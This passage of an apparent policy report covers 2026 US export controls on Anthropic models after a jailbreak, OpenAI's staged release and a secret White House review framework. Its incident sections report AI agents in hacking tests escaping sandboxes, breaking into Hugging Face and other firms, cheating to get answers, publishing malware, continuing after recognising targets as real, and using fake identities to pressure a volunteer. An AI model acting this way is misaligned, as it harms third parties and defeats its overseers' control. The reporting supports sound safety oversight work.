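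This was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The law firm warned its clients that foreign employees could use the controlled model unknowingly, without logging in to a chatbot, if their company's sales or coding software sent requests to Fable automatically.

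### The reported jailbreak

Officials were worried about a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported for Fable 5. A jailbreak is a technique that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the jailbroken model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to less capable models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get from other models.

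Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but it had outside support. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

The administration's side comes mostly from an unnamed senior official. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. The official may have been referring to the company's resistance to withdrawing Fable. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that officials had asked Anthropic to pull the model voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted. Anthropic's statement of June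 12 says the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which would explain why it saw no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users.

The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out. At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), would neither confirm nor deny this. S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that work belonged to CAISI. But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent the letter and the later ones, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

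### Is using a model an export?

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which those rules allow BIS to send to tell one company, privately and in writing, that it now needs a licence for some transaction. The requirement applies at once, without public notice and comment. BIS had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal, but had not used them to control who may use an AI model.

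Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two legal authorities the letter cited. The first is a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the letter covered nearly everyone who is not an American citizen or lawful resident, and it did not explain what military-intelligence use the models made possible. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

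Both authorities require an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export. Giving a foreign engineer a copy of Fable's weights would probably qualify. An ordinary user receives only answers to prompts, not the weights or source code. BIS said in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

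The department could reply that access to a model is as good as a release because of distillation, in which someone trains another model on the first model's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories do this. But engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the regulations still exclude that version from deemed exports. The administration had also given up a clearer route in May 2025, when it rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have put model weights on the list of controlled items.

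Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who had supported the order, was more favourable to the government. In Lawfare he called the legal framework "at least facially plausible", unlike the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also raised the possibility that individual answers could count as technology if they contained information needed to develop other controlled items. The letter, though, applied the licence requirement to the models and did not mention individual answers.

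On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick for the legal and factual basis of the controls. In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026), they asked twelve questions, including whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies, and whether it had tested other companies' models against the same standard. Kessler later told the House that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, arguing among other things that Fable and its outputs are informational materials.

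### How access returned

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day after the letter arrived. On June 26, Lutnick told the company in writing that their work had "yielded significant progress" and that Mythos 5 could go to "certain trusted partners", according to a Bloomberg report in Fortune (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. Fable 5, the version with stronger safeguards, remained unavailable to the public. On June 30, 18 days after the first letter, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

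Anthropic had meanwhile added a newly trained classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic says it blocks the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also wrongly flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead.

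Anthropic also promised to give government officials access to any model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to its safeguards, before broad release. Company staff will work alongside the evaluators. Anthropic will also report significant jailbreaks, supply computing power for government research, and join the vulnerability clearinghouse that the order set up. Some of this resembles what the order invites developers to do, but the promises cover more than hacking and include testing the safeguards. Anthropic published them on the day the controls ended. DW reports that Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, which Reuters saw, linked the decision to commitments by the company, including one to detect and address security risks proactively.

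With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The proposal scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily someone else could find it.

The Amazon finding would score low on the first of these, according to Anthropic's account of its own tests. A government using such a scale could still choose its own threshold for action, but a company would have a better idea of what might trigger a recall.

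### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day that Lutnick partly cleared Mythos 5. The model came in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, of which Sol is the most powerful. Only about 20 companies could use them at first. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved each company. OpenAI described them more mildly as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". That wording could mean that OpenAI only told officials who the partners were, but approval seems closer to what happened. Axios also reports that OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer.

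OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met with the White House in early June. OpenAI's own tests put Sol below "critical", the most dangerous level of hacking ability in its internal safety policy. In trials on the Firefox and Chrome browsers, Sol found the beginnings of an exploit but did not produce a working one, according to Fortune (2026). The government had no finished threshold of its own because the classified benchmark was not due until August.

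OpenAI complied but wrote publicly that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users and defenders. The company said it had agreed because it thought this was the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a "green light", and that night OpenAI announced a public launch for July 9. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies", according to a statement quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Altman said at the launch that OpenAI had made "many changes" after a "collaborative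 back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). The testing may well have improved the model or its safeguards.

### Partner lists and Google's early access

On July 17 CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now also deciding which organisations could use the most advanced Anthropic and OpenAI models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report. Anthropic had previously chosen the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI those of its similar program, Daybreak, but both companies now needed government approval for their lists under an initiative called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary. CNBC's account relies on anonymous sources,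 but it is consistent with Anthropic's June 30 statement that it was still coordinating with the government on extending Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners at home and abroad. The export controls had ended by then.

Google's experience looks much easier. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on July 21 Google announced it had let officials use 3.5 Flash Cyber before launch. The article mentions no delay and no limits on Google's customers. Google DeepMind had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, so this kind of early access didn't require a new framework or a threat.

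### The July drafts

Negotiations over general rules went on alongside these cases. *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) relayed a July 2 Financial Times report that the government was discussing voluntary standards with AI companies and might announce them within a week. The standards would set benchmarks and timelines for advanced models and clarify who could get access to them in the United States and abroad. The talks took longer than that, and on July 29 *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) described the framework as close to final, with open questions about the review process, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the scheme was truly voluntary.

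By then ONCD had reportedly sent a draft to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three had returned joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Their only known request was to keep running A/B tests, which compare two versions of a model, during development without government interference. The White House accepted this, according to a Politico report cited in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers compare versions constantly, so waiting up to 30 days for each one would be impractical.

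Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), published on August 3, says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft before the deadline. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* seems to contradict this. Its sources said on August 4 that companies including those three had yet to see details of the framework. Most likely they had seen a draft but not the finished text. In that case they would not have known which of their other edits had been kept.

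### Was the review voluntary in practice?

Many people doubted that a leading developer could turn the government down, and the best evidence for their view is an exchange at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next company to come forward. According to S&P Global, Kessler replied that developers who ignore the order's process now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict who gets their models. That testimony connected a voluntary program with the power used against Anthropic. The disclaimer in Section 3(c) doesn't cover that power, which comes from a different law. Even a control that a court eventually struck down could keep a company's product off the market for weeks.

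Anthropic's case doesn't quite match Kessler's warning, however, because the company had let the government test Fable before release and, if its account is right, had received approval. It still lost access to its market. Cooperating before release therefore didn't protect the company from export controls afterward, which weakens one reason for joining the framework. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee, complained that the government was increasingly making policy through private letters to individual companies. In August, senators raised the lack of public standards in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office.

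Federal contracts are another possible source of pressure. Bove writes that Anthropic still relies heavily on them and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which open hostility with the administration could have jeopardised. The Pentagon's supply-chain designation had already shown that a dispute over terms could cost a company government business. But this argument rests on incentives. Campus Technology notes that the administration has not publicly confirmed any link between the review and federal funding or purchasing. None of the summer's reports describes an official threatening a contract to get a model tested.

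A company that stays out of voluntary review also risks more blame if something goes wrong. Ropes & Gray warned in June that such companies could face informal pressure and damage to their reputation, particularly once their competitors had joined. If criminals used an untested model to shut down a hospital, the model's developer would have to explain why it had turned down a government test. Company lawyers have good reason to weigh this risk, but any voluntary safety scheme creates it, even if officials never apply pressure.

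The White House answers that the order requires no permission and that companies decide when to release their models. OpenAI's case partly supports this. No report describes a legal command to OpenAI, and the company launched publicly 13 days after its restricted release, having asked for a better process in the meantime. But it agreed to the restrictions while Fable was still offline, and it presented them as the quickest way to a wide release. It is hard to know what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused, since no company is known to have refused them after June 12. The few developers with the strongest closed models could legally refuse under the order, but doing so carried a risk that Kessler had described in public.

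The framework does not apply to most AI companies. It covers only closed models that are among the most capable available and pose a risk to national security, according to several unnamed sources in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Developers of open-weight models, or of closed models well behind the frontier, would have nothing to submit, so the criticism that voluntary review is compulsory in practice largely fails for them. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that some smaller laboratories outside the framework feared customers would come to prefer closed models that looked government-approved.

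## The OpenAI and Anthropic model breaches disclosed before the meeting

The government's interventions in June and July concerned who outside a company could use its models. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during the companies' tests. OpenAI reported one case on July 21, and Anthropic reported three on July 30, five days before the White House meeting.

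### The Hugging Face breach

On July 16, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into some of the systems that run its live service. *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the whole intrusion to an autonomous AI agent, but Hugging Face did not yet know which model powered the agent. The company had already reported the break-in to law enforcement.

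Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI was testing both on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and had reduced their safeguards to measure their full abilities. The test ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents got out of the sandbox, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them. A week later, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never intended to offer to the public.

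OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26, three weeks after the White House meeting. It attributes most of the activity to the prototype. The agents reached the internet on July 8, got into Hugging Face's production systems on July 11 and extended their access until July 13. In its own reconstruction, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The count starts before the July 11 break-in because it includes the agents' preparations on another company's servers.

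According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. They also obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face says the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appear to relate to ExploitGym and a similar test, CyberGym. It found no sign that they had altered the public models or datasets on its site.

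The agents also took over a customer's application on Modal Labs, a New York cloud company, and used it as a base for the attack. Reuters reported this on July 28, according to the AI Incident Database. Modal says its own platform was not compromised. The agents stored files and stolen credentials in a user's account at a company that OpenAI does not name. OpenAI counted four affected accounts on four outside services, two of which the agents only read.

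Agents also broke into OpenAI's own internal research systems between July 13 and 19, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra but with different later training, carried out part of this activity. OpenAI says none of the activity affected its customers' data.

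The agents gained nothing on the test from this. Many already had the correct answers but kept looking for the official solutions because they had read online that the scoring also checked how a model reached its answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The difficulty of the tasks may also have encouraged cheating. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. At least one agent noted in its written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", but continued.

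### Missed warnings

OpenAI had earlier chances to notice the problem. The technical report says an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. After agents caused an outage on July 4, OpenAI took the affected system offline and repaired it. The company resumed its hacking tests on July 7, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

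After reading Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted the company on July 17 as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not connect the breach to its models until July 20, a day after another alert. By then Hugging Face had detected the intrusion, partly with AI tools, and shut it down.

When Hugging Face tried to investigate using commercial AI models, the models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish analysing an attack from carrying one out. The company instead used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines. It said this was not an argument against safeguards, but it advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack.

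### What OpenAI and Hugging Face concluded

In July OpenAI called the breach "an unprecedented cyber incident" and said that security had to keep pace with its models' capabilities. By August it called it a "warning shot" for itself and the world. OpenAI identified four behaviours behind the breach: cheating to get a better score, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. Its review found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating, and that more serious cheating had become more common as training went on. OpenAI shut down the prototype, locked away its weights and tightened the isolation of its test systems.

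OpenAI also says the safeguards on its commercial products would have caught much of the behaviour. In OpenAI's experiments after the breach, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack outside infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. These results are preliminary, and they don't settle how to test a model safely when the test requires turning safeguards off. OpenAI had the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate the models' behaviour, and they published a separate report.

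Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In OpenAI's statement, he said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety and that every defender should have access to AI. One would expect this view from a company whose business is sharing models openly, though Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 gave him a concrete example.

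### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to start checking its own records on July 23. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the same day and went on to review 141,006 test runs. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

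In each case the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it had to break into a machine on a network and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic's instructions said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the environment. The instructions also set no limits on where the model could look.

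The most serious incident involved Claude Opus 4.7. The fictional company it was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website, and in four runs the model attacked the real company. The model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning, but it didn't stop.

Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public registry of code packages. The software stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company that checks packages for malware. Mythos 5 obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers'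 clocks showed the year 2026.

In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its assigned target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, meaning that the main fault lay in the test setup and not in what the models were trying to do. It stressed that its models had found an open connection, whereas OpenAI's had forced their way out. It also expressed "cautious optimism" because its newest model had stopped by itself, but acknowledged that three different incidents were not a controlled comparison.

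The setup explains why the models began attacking real systems, but it doesn't fully explain why Opus 4.7 kept going. In two of its four runs, the model reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise, which fits Anthropic's account of a mistaken belief. But a person who noticed that the company was real would still have had good reason to stop and ask. Anthropic conceded that Mythos 5 also went further than it wants its models to go.

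### The British tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published related findings at about the same time. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model AISI checked in its hacking tests tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* puts the number of models at five, all from OpenAI and Anthropic. When AISI asked the models afterwards about what they had done, they described it as wrong less than half the time. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model tried to get into AISI's testing infrastructure through an outside service. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage.

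AISI then had a more serious incident of its own. Between July 25 and 28 it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the developers' filters. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in the week of the White House meeting, says that agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of the runs. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and used them to pressure a volunteer to accept malicious code into a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI found no resulting harm and says no agent broke out of its sandbox.

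AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are weak evidence of which model is safer, because most of the actions came from one long episode involving a single Mythos 5 agent.

### Public reaction

The security expert Bruce Schneier asked on August 3 why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the federal computer fraud statute. He compared the breach to the Morris worm, a student's experiment that spread across the early internet in 1988, and wrote that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. The order had told the Attorney General two months earlier to prioritise crimes committed with AI. But the main offences in the statute require intentional access, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI meant to break into Hugging Face.

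METR called for independent inquiries into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Both companies had brought in outside reviewers but had arranged those reviews themselves.

Observers also disagreed about whether the disclosures showed a pattern. The day Anthropic's report came out, the programmer Simon Willison wrote on his blog that this was "turning into something of a pattern" (Willison, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler was more cautious. In its memo *What Anthropic's July 30 evaluation review adds for organizations deploying AI agents*, it argued that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was no longer hypothetical.

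Later events favoured Willison. In the week of the White House meeting, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a test, again in an environment run by Irregular, Nolan reports. News broke on September 23 that an OpenAI agent had hacked Australia's Medicare website (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*). *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed the four incidents on October 16, including two that it rated "critical" and had taken months to discover or disclose.

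In Congress, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23 and cited the Hugging Face breach as an example. Their bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on the order of the Secretary of Homeland Security. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* notes that the bill's incident-reporting duty excludes incidents during "structured testing", so it would not have covered this breach. The bill's draft dates from July 13, before anyone outside the companies knew of the breach. Letters to Congress and the White House also cited the breaches. The framework has no known requirement to report such incidents publicly.

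### Harm before a release date

The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* says the incidents strengthened the push for testing and made even some of the industry's allies more comfortable with a government role. The incidents did not prompt the framework, which Trump had already ordered in June. But they provided evidence that was missing in the spring, when AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview could successfully attack well-defended systems. OpenAI's agents later broke into the production systems of a large technology company that was able to detect them.

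The breaches also bore out O'Brien's concern about models that companies never plan to release. The order's access period could not have applied to the prototype that did most of the damage, and OpenAI had no duty to ask the government about it. Government testers had, however, already examined GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on July 9, the day Hugging Face's log begins. GPT-5.6 agents with reduced safeguards still joined the attack inside OpenAI's own test.

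A review shortly before release also comes after the developer's own hacking tests, during which the agents escaped. To prevent a repeat, a government would have to examine how companies contain their models during development. The order sets no rules for containing a model during a test, whether a company or an agency runs it. AISI's experience shows that government testers need such rules too.

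The classified benchmark might also miss part of the danger, because the order asks agencies to measure what a model can do. These incidents depended on both the models' capability and how they behaved when a task was too hard or its limits were unclear. AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, so officials could not tell from a hacking score alone which models were likely to go beyond their instructions.

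## The White House meeting of August 4, 2026

The order's deadline, August 1, fell on a Saturday and passed without a public announcement. On Monday, August 3, an unnamed White House official told several news organisations that the framework "was complete by the deadline" and that talks with industry about next steps were under way. The official would not tell Axios what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* and CNA's *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026) also report the confirmation and a meeting planned for the next day, but give no details. The official did not say who would attend.

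It is less clear whether the agencies had also finished the classified benchmark, which the order lists as a separate task with the same deadline. The official's quoted words mention only the framework. In *Meta, Anthropic invited to meet with Trump officials about AI safety testing* (Rozen, 2026), Reuters paraphrased the official as saying that the administration had settled the details of the hacking tests. But the official told Reuters nothing about the metrics or how the government would report results.

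The companies arrived under some pressure. The week before, more than 1,200 employees of the largest AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed an open letter asking the government for tools to slow the development of advanced models, CNN reported. Hugging Face published its reconstruction of the July break-in on the day of the meeting, and OpenAI reported two more security breaches a few hours after it ended.

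### Host and format

ONCD hosted the meeting, according to one person who spoke to The Information. Five other people told the publication that the administration had invited "staffers" from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other large technology companies. Axios also called it a staff-level meeting. CNA and *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) referred to "AI executives". The descriptions are compatible if companies sent, for example, their heads of policy.

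No report places Trump or any company's chief executive at the meeting. The headline of Gioino (2026), *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*, suggests that the president took part, but the article refers only to the White House meeting with companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had visited the White House the week before to discuss the tests and the company's upcoming models, a company spokesperson told Reuters. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Bessent, Lutnick and Trump that same week, according to Mitchell.

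There may have been more than one session. On Monday, Axios wrote that the White House would hold "a staff-level meeting". Its two stories from the day of the event, including *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, refer to "meetings", but a later one mentions only "an early-August meeting". Other outlets describe a single meeting. Reports also differ on how many firms attended. Semafor wrote that officials briefed "a handful" of firms, and a source told Nolan that only a handful were in the room when officials discussed the framework. The Chinese business outlet Yicai put the number at more than ten, without giving a source, in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Separate sessions for larger and smaller firms would explain both counts, but no report gives a time or guest list for a second session.

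### Who attended

The White House published no list of participants. Meta is the only company reported to have confirmed its invitation on the record, which a spokesperson did to Reuters the day before the meeting. Unnamed sources identified the other invitees. Anthropic, Google and Meta declined to comment to CNN about the meeting. OpenAI referred CNN to a blog post by its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, who wrote that the administration's expected action "could be an important step".

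Forlini's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, which Fortune published on the evening of August 4, gives the fullest list of attendees. It was the first to report that Microsoft attended, and it mentions "a variety of smaller companies" without naming any. It omits Google, probably because of an oversight or a gap in what Forlini's sources knew, since several other reports place Google at the meeting.

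| Company | Reports before the meeting | Reports after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Information, CNN | Forlini, Mitchell, Nolan |
| Anthropic | The Information, Rozen, CNN | Forlini, Mitchell, Nolan |
| Google | The Information, CNN | Mitchell, Nolan |
| Meta | Rozen (company spokesperson), CNN | Forlini, Nolan |
| Nvidia | None | Axios, Forlini, Nolan |
| Microsoft | None | Forlini |
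| Smaller firms | None | Forlini (no names) |

AFP's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) and Yicai both list all six named companies. AFP attributes its account to American media, so its list adds little independent evidence that Microsoft attended. The evidence for Microsoft's attendance comes mainly from Forlini's sources.

None of these reports mentions xAI, Amazon or Reflection AI. xAI had signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May, Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak that led to the export controls on Anthropic, and Reflection AI had attended ONCD's May briefing on the planned order. Schwartz and Palazzolo reported in *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release* that cloud providers, chip companies, cybersecurity firms and banks had also sent people to that briefing. The August reports mention no banks or cybersecurity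 firms, though such companies are obvious candidates to become trusted partners.

Any of these firms could still have attended, either among the smaller companies Forlini mentioned or without being reported. No one had reported before the meeting that Microsoft was coming. The reports also don't mention independent testers, members of Congress or allied governments.

### How officials showed the document

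Officials explained the framework to the companies and told them that the White House would not publish it. They also said the framework did not cover open-weight models for now, and they encouraged developers to submit models close to release.

The White House let attendees look at the document but not scan or photograph it, according to unnamed sources in a later Axios story, *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*. Axios wrote that the companies involved were "essentially relying on memory". No other outlet reported the restriction independently, and Axios did not mention whether attendees could take notes by hand.

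If the account is right, a developer had to decide whether to hand over an unreleased model under terms that its lawyers could not reread. A single word can matter a great deal in rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were better placed because they had commented on a draft in July and could compare what they remembered with that text. There is no report that Meta, Nvidia or Microsoft had seen the draft. The restriction may also help explain why later press accounts of the framework contain so little detail, since even a willing source had no copy to share.

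Two sources told Mitchell that some people in the industry felt officials had given little guidance on how the framework would work. Others defended this, saying the framework was meant to change as the technology developed.

### Final text or draft

Reporters disagreed about whether the companies had seen a finished document. Fortune published both versions within about an hour and a half. Gioino called the framework "finished", and Forlini then called it "the current draft of the proposal" and said it was unclear whether the text was final. AFP wrote that the two sides had met "to finalize" the process.

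Most of the evidence suggests that the text was finished. The White House official had called it complete the day before, The Information's sources expected to review a "completed version", and the later Axios story calls the document shown in August the "final copy". AFP was summarising other outlets, so the main support for calling it a draft comes from Forlini's sources, who may have meant that much was still undecided. PYMNTS's *White House to Present AI Oversight Framework to Tech Giants Tuesday* reports that The Information did not know beforehand whether officials would ask for more feedback or only present the text.

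The framework's text was probably final in August, but the procedure for using it was still unsettled. In the later Axios story, a White House official said the administration "continues to work with industry stakeholders" on putting the framework into practice, and sources listed several basic questions that still had no answer.

It is also uncertain what the companies committed to, if anything. Nolan wrote two days after the meeting that those present "agreed to the proposed arrangement", but gave no source and did not explain what agreeing involved. The other accounts describe officials briefing the companies, or reviewing or previewing the framework with them. None mentions a signature or a vote, and no company is reported to have announced that it would take part. In a voluntary scheme, "agreed" might mean only that nobody objected. Semafor reported a worry in the industry that firms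 left out of the briefing might know too little to opt in, which suggests that people in the industry still saw participation as a choice each company had yet to make.

### The promised public event

The invitation said the meeting would cover next steps and an unspecified related event, according to The Information's source. Semafor also heard of the event on the morning of August 4 but could not find out what it was. After the meeting, people familiar with it told Semafor that officials had promised a public event later in August to promote the framework. Semafor noted the irony, as the same officials had just said the public would not see the document.

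Forlini's sources said attendees "floated the idea of a future event", which Forlini guessed might be for further discussion. Yicai, citing reports published after the meeting, wrote that participants were still discussing whether they needed to meet again to settle details. All of these accounts may refer to the same plan. A publicity event seems more likely than another negotiating session, because Semafor's version is more specific and fits the wording of the invitation.

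There is no known report that the event took place in August. On September 10, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration still had not released the framework. In late September, the White House held a roundtable with Trump and the heads of AI companies, which ended with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signing a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. If this roundtable grew out of the August plan, it came a month late and promoted a different document.

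### Who was in charge

CNN named Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick among the officials leading the work. The order had assigned the framework to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and required them only to consult Cairncross and the Commerce Department, which Lutnick heads. But Cairncross's office hosted the meeting, and CNN's list, which may be incomplete, includes nobody from the NSA or CISA.

No single office was in overall charge. Just before the meeting, several people at AI companies told CNN that the administration had not chosen a person or organisation to lead its dealings with them. It was also unclear who would lead the reviews. After the meeting, Axios reported that officials from various parts of the administration would share the reviewing. Officials said several branches of government needed to be involved because AI affects so many areas. That is a reasonable case for sharing the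 testing, which needs the NSA's hackers as well as people who understand banks and power grids, but it doesn't explain why companies had no single point of contact. The spring's disputes between the Treasury, ONCD and the Commerce Department suggest that none of them wanted to give up the lead.

The lack of a lead office was a practical problem for any developer with a model nearly ready for release, because it would need to know whom to call, when, and who would then have access to the model's weights. Weeks after the meeting, sources told Axios that companies still had no clear answer on how to approach the government for a review.

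## What is known of the framework's terms

The companies left the August 4 meeting without a copy of the framework. Its publicly known terms come from anonymous sources who spoke to reporters. Three news organisations published most of these details within about a day. Axios relied on several sources briefed on the meetings. Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026), in The Wall Street Journal, cites people familiar with the matter. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026), in Politico, cites three people who know the policy.

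| Subject | Reported term | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
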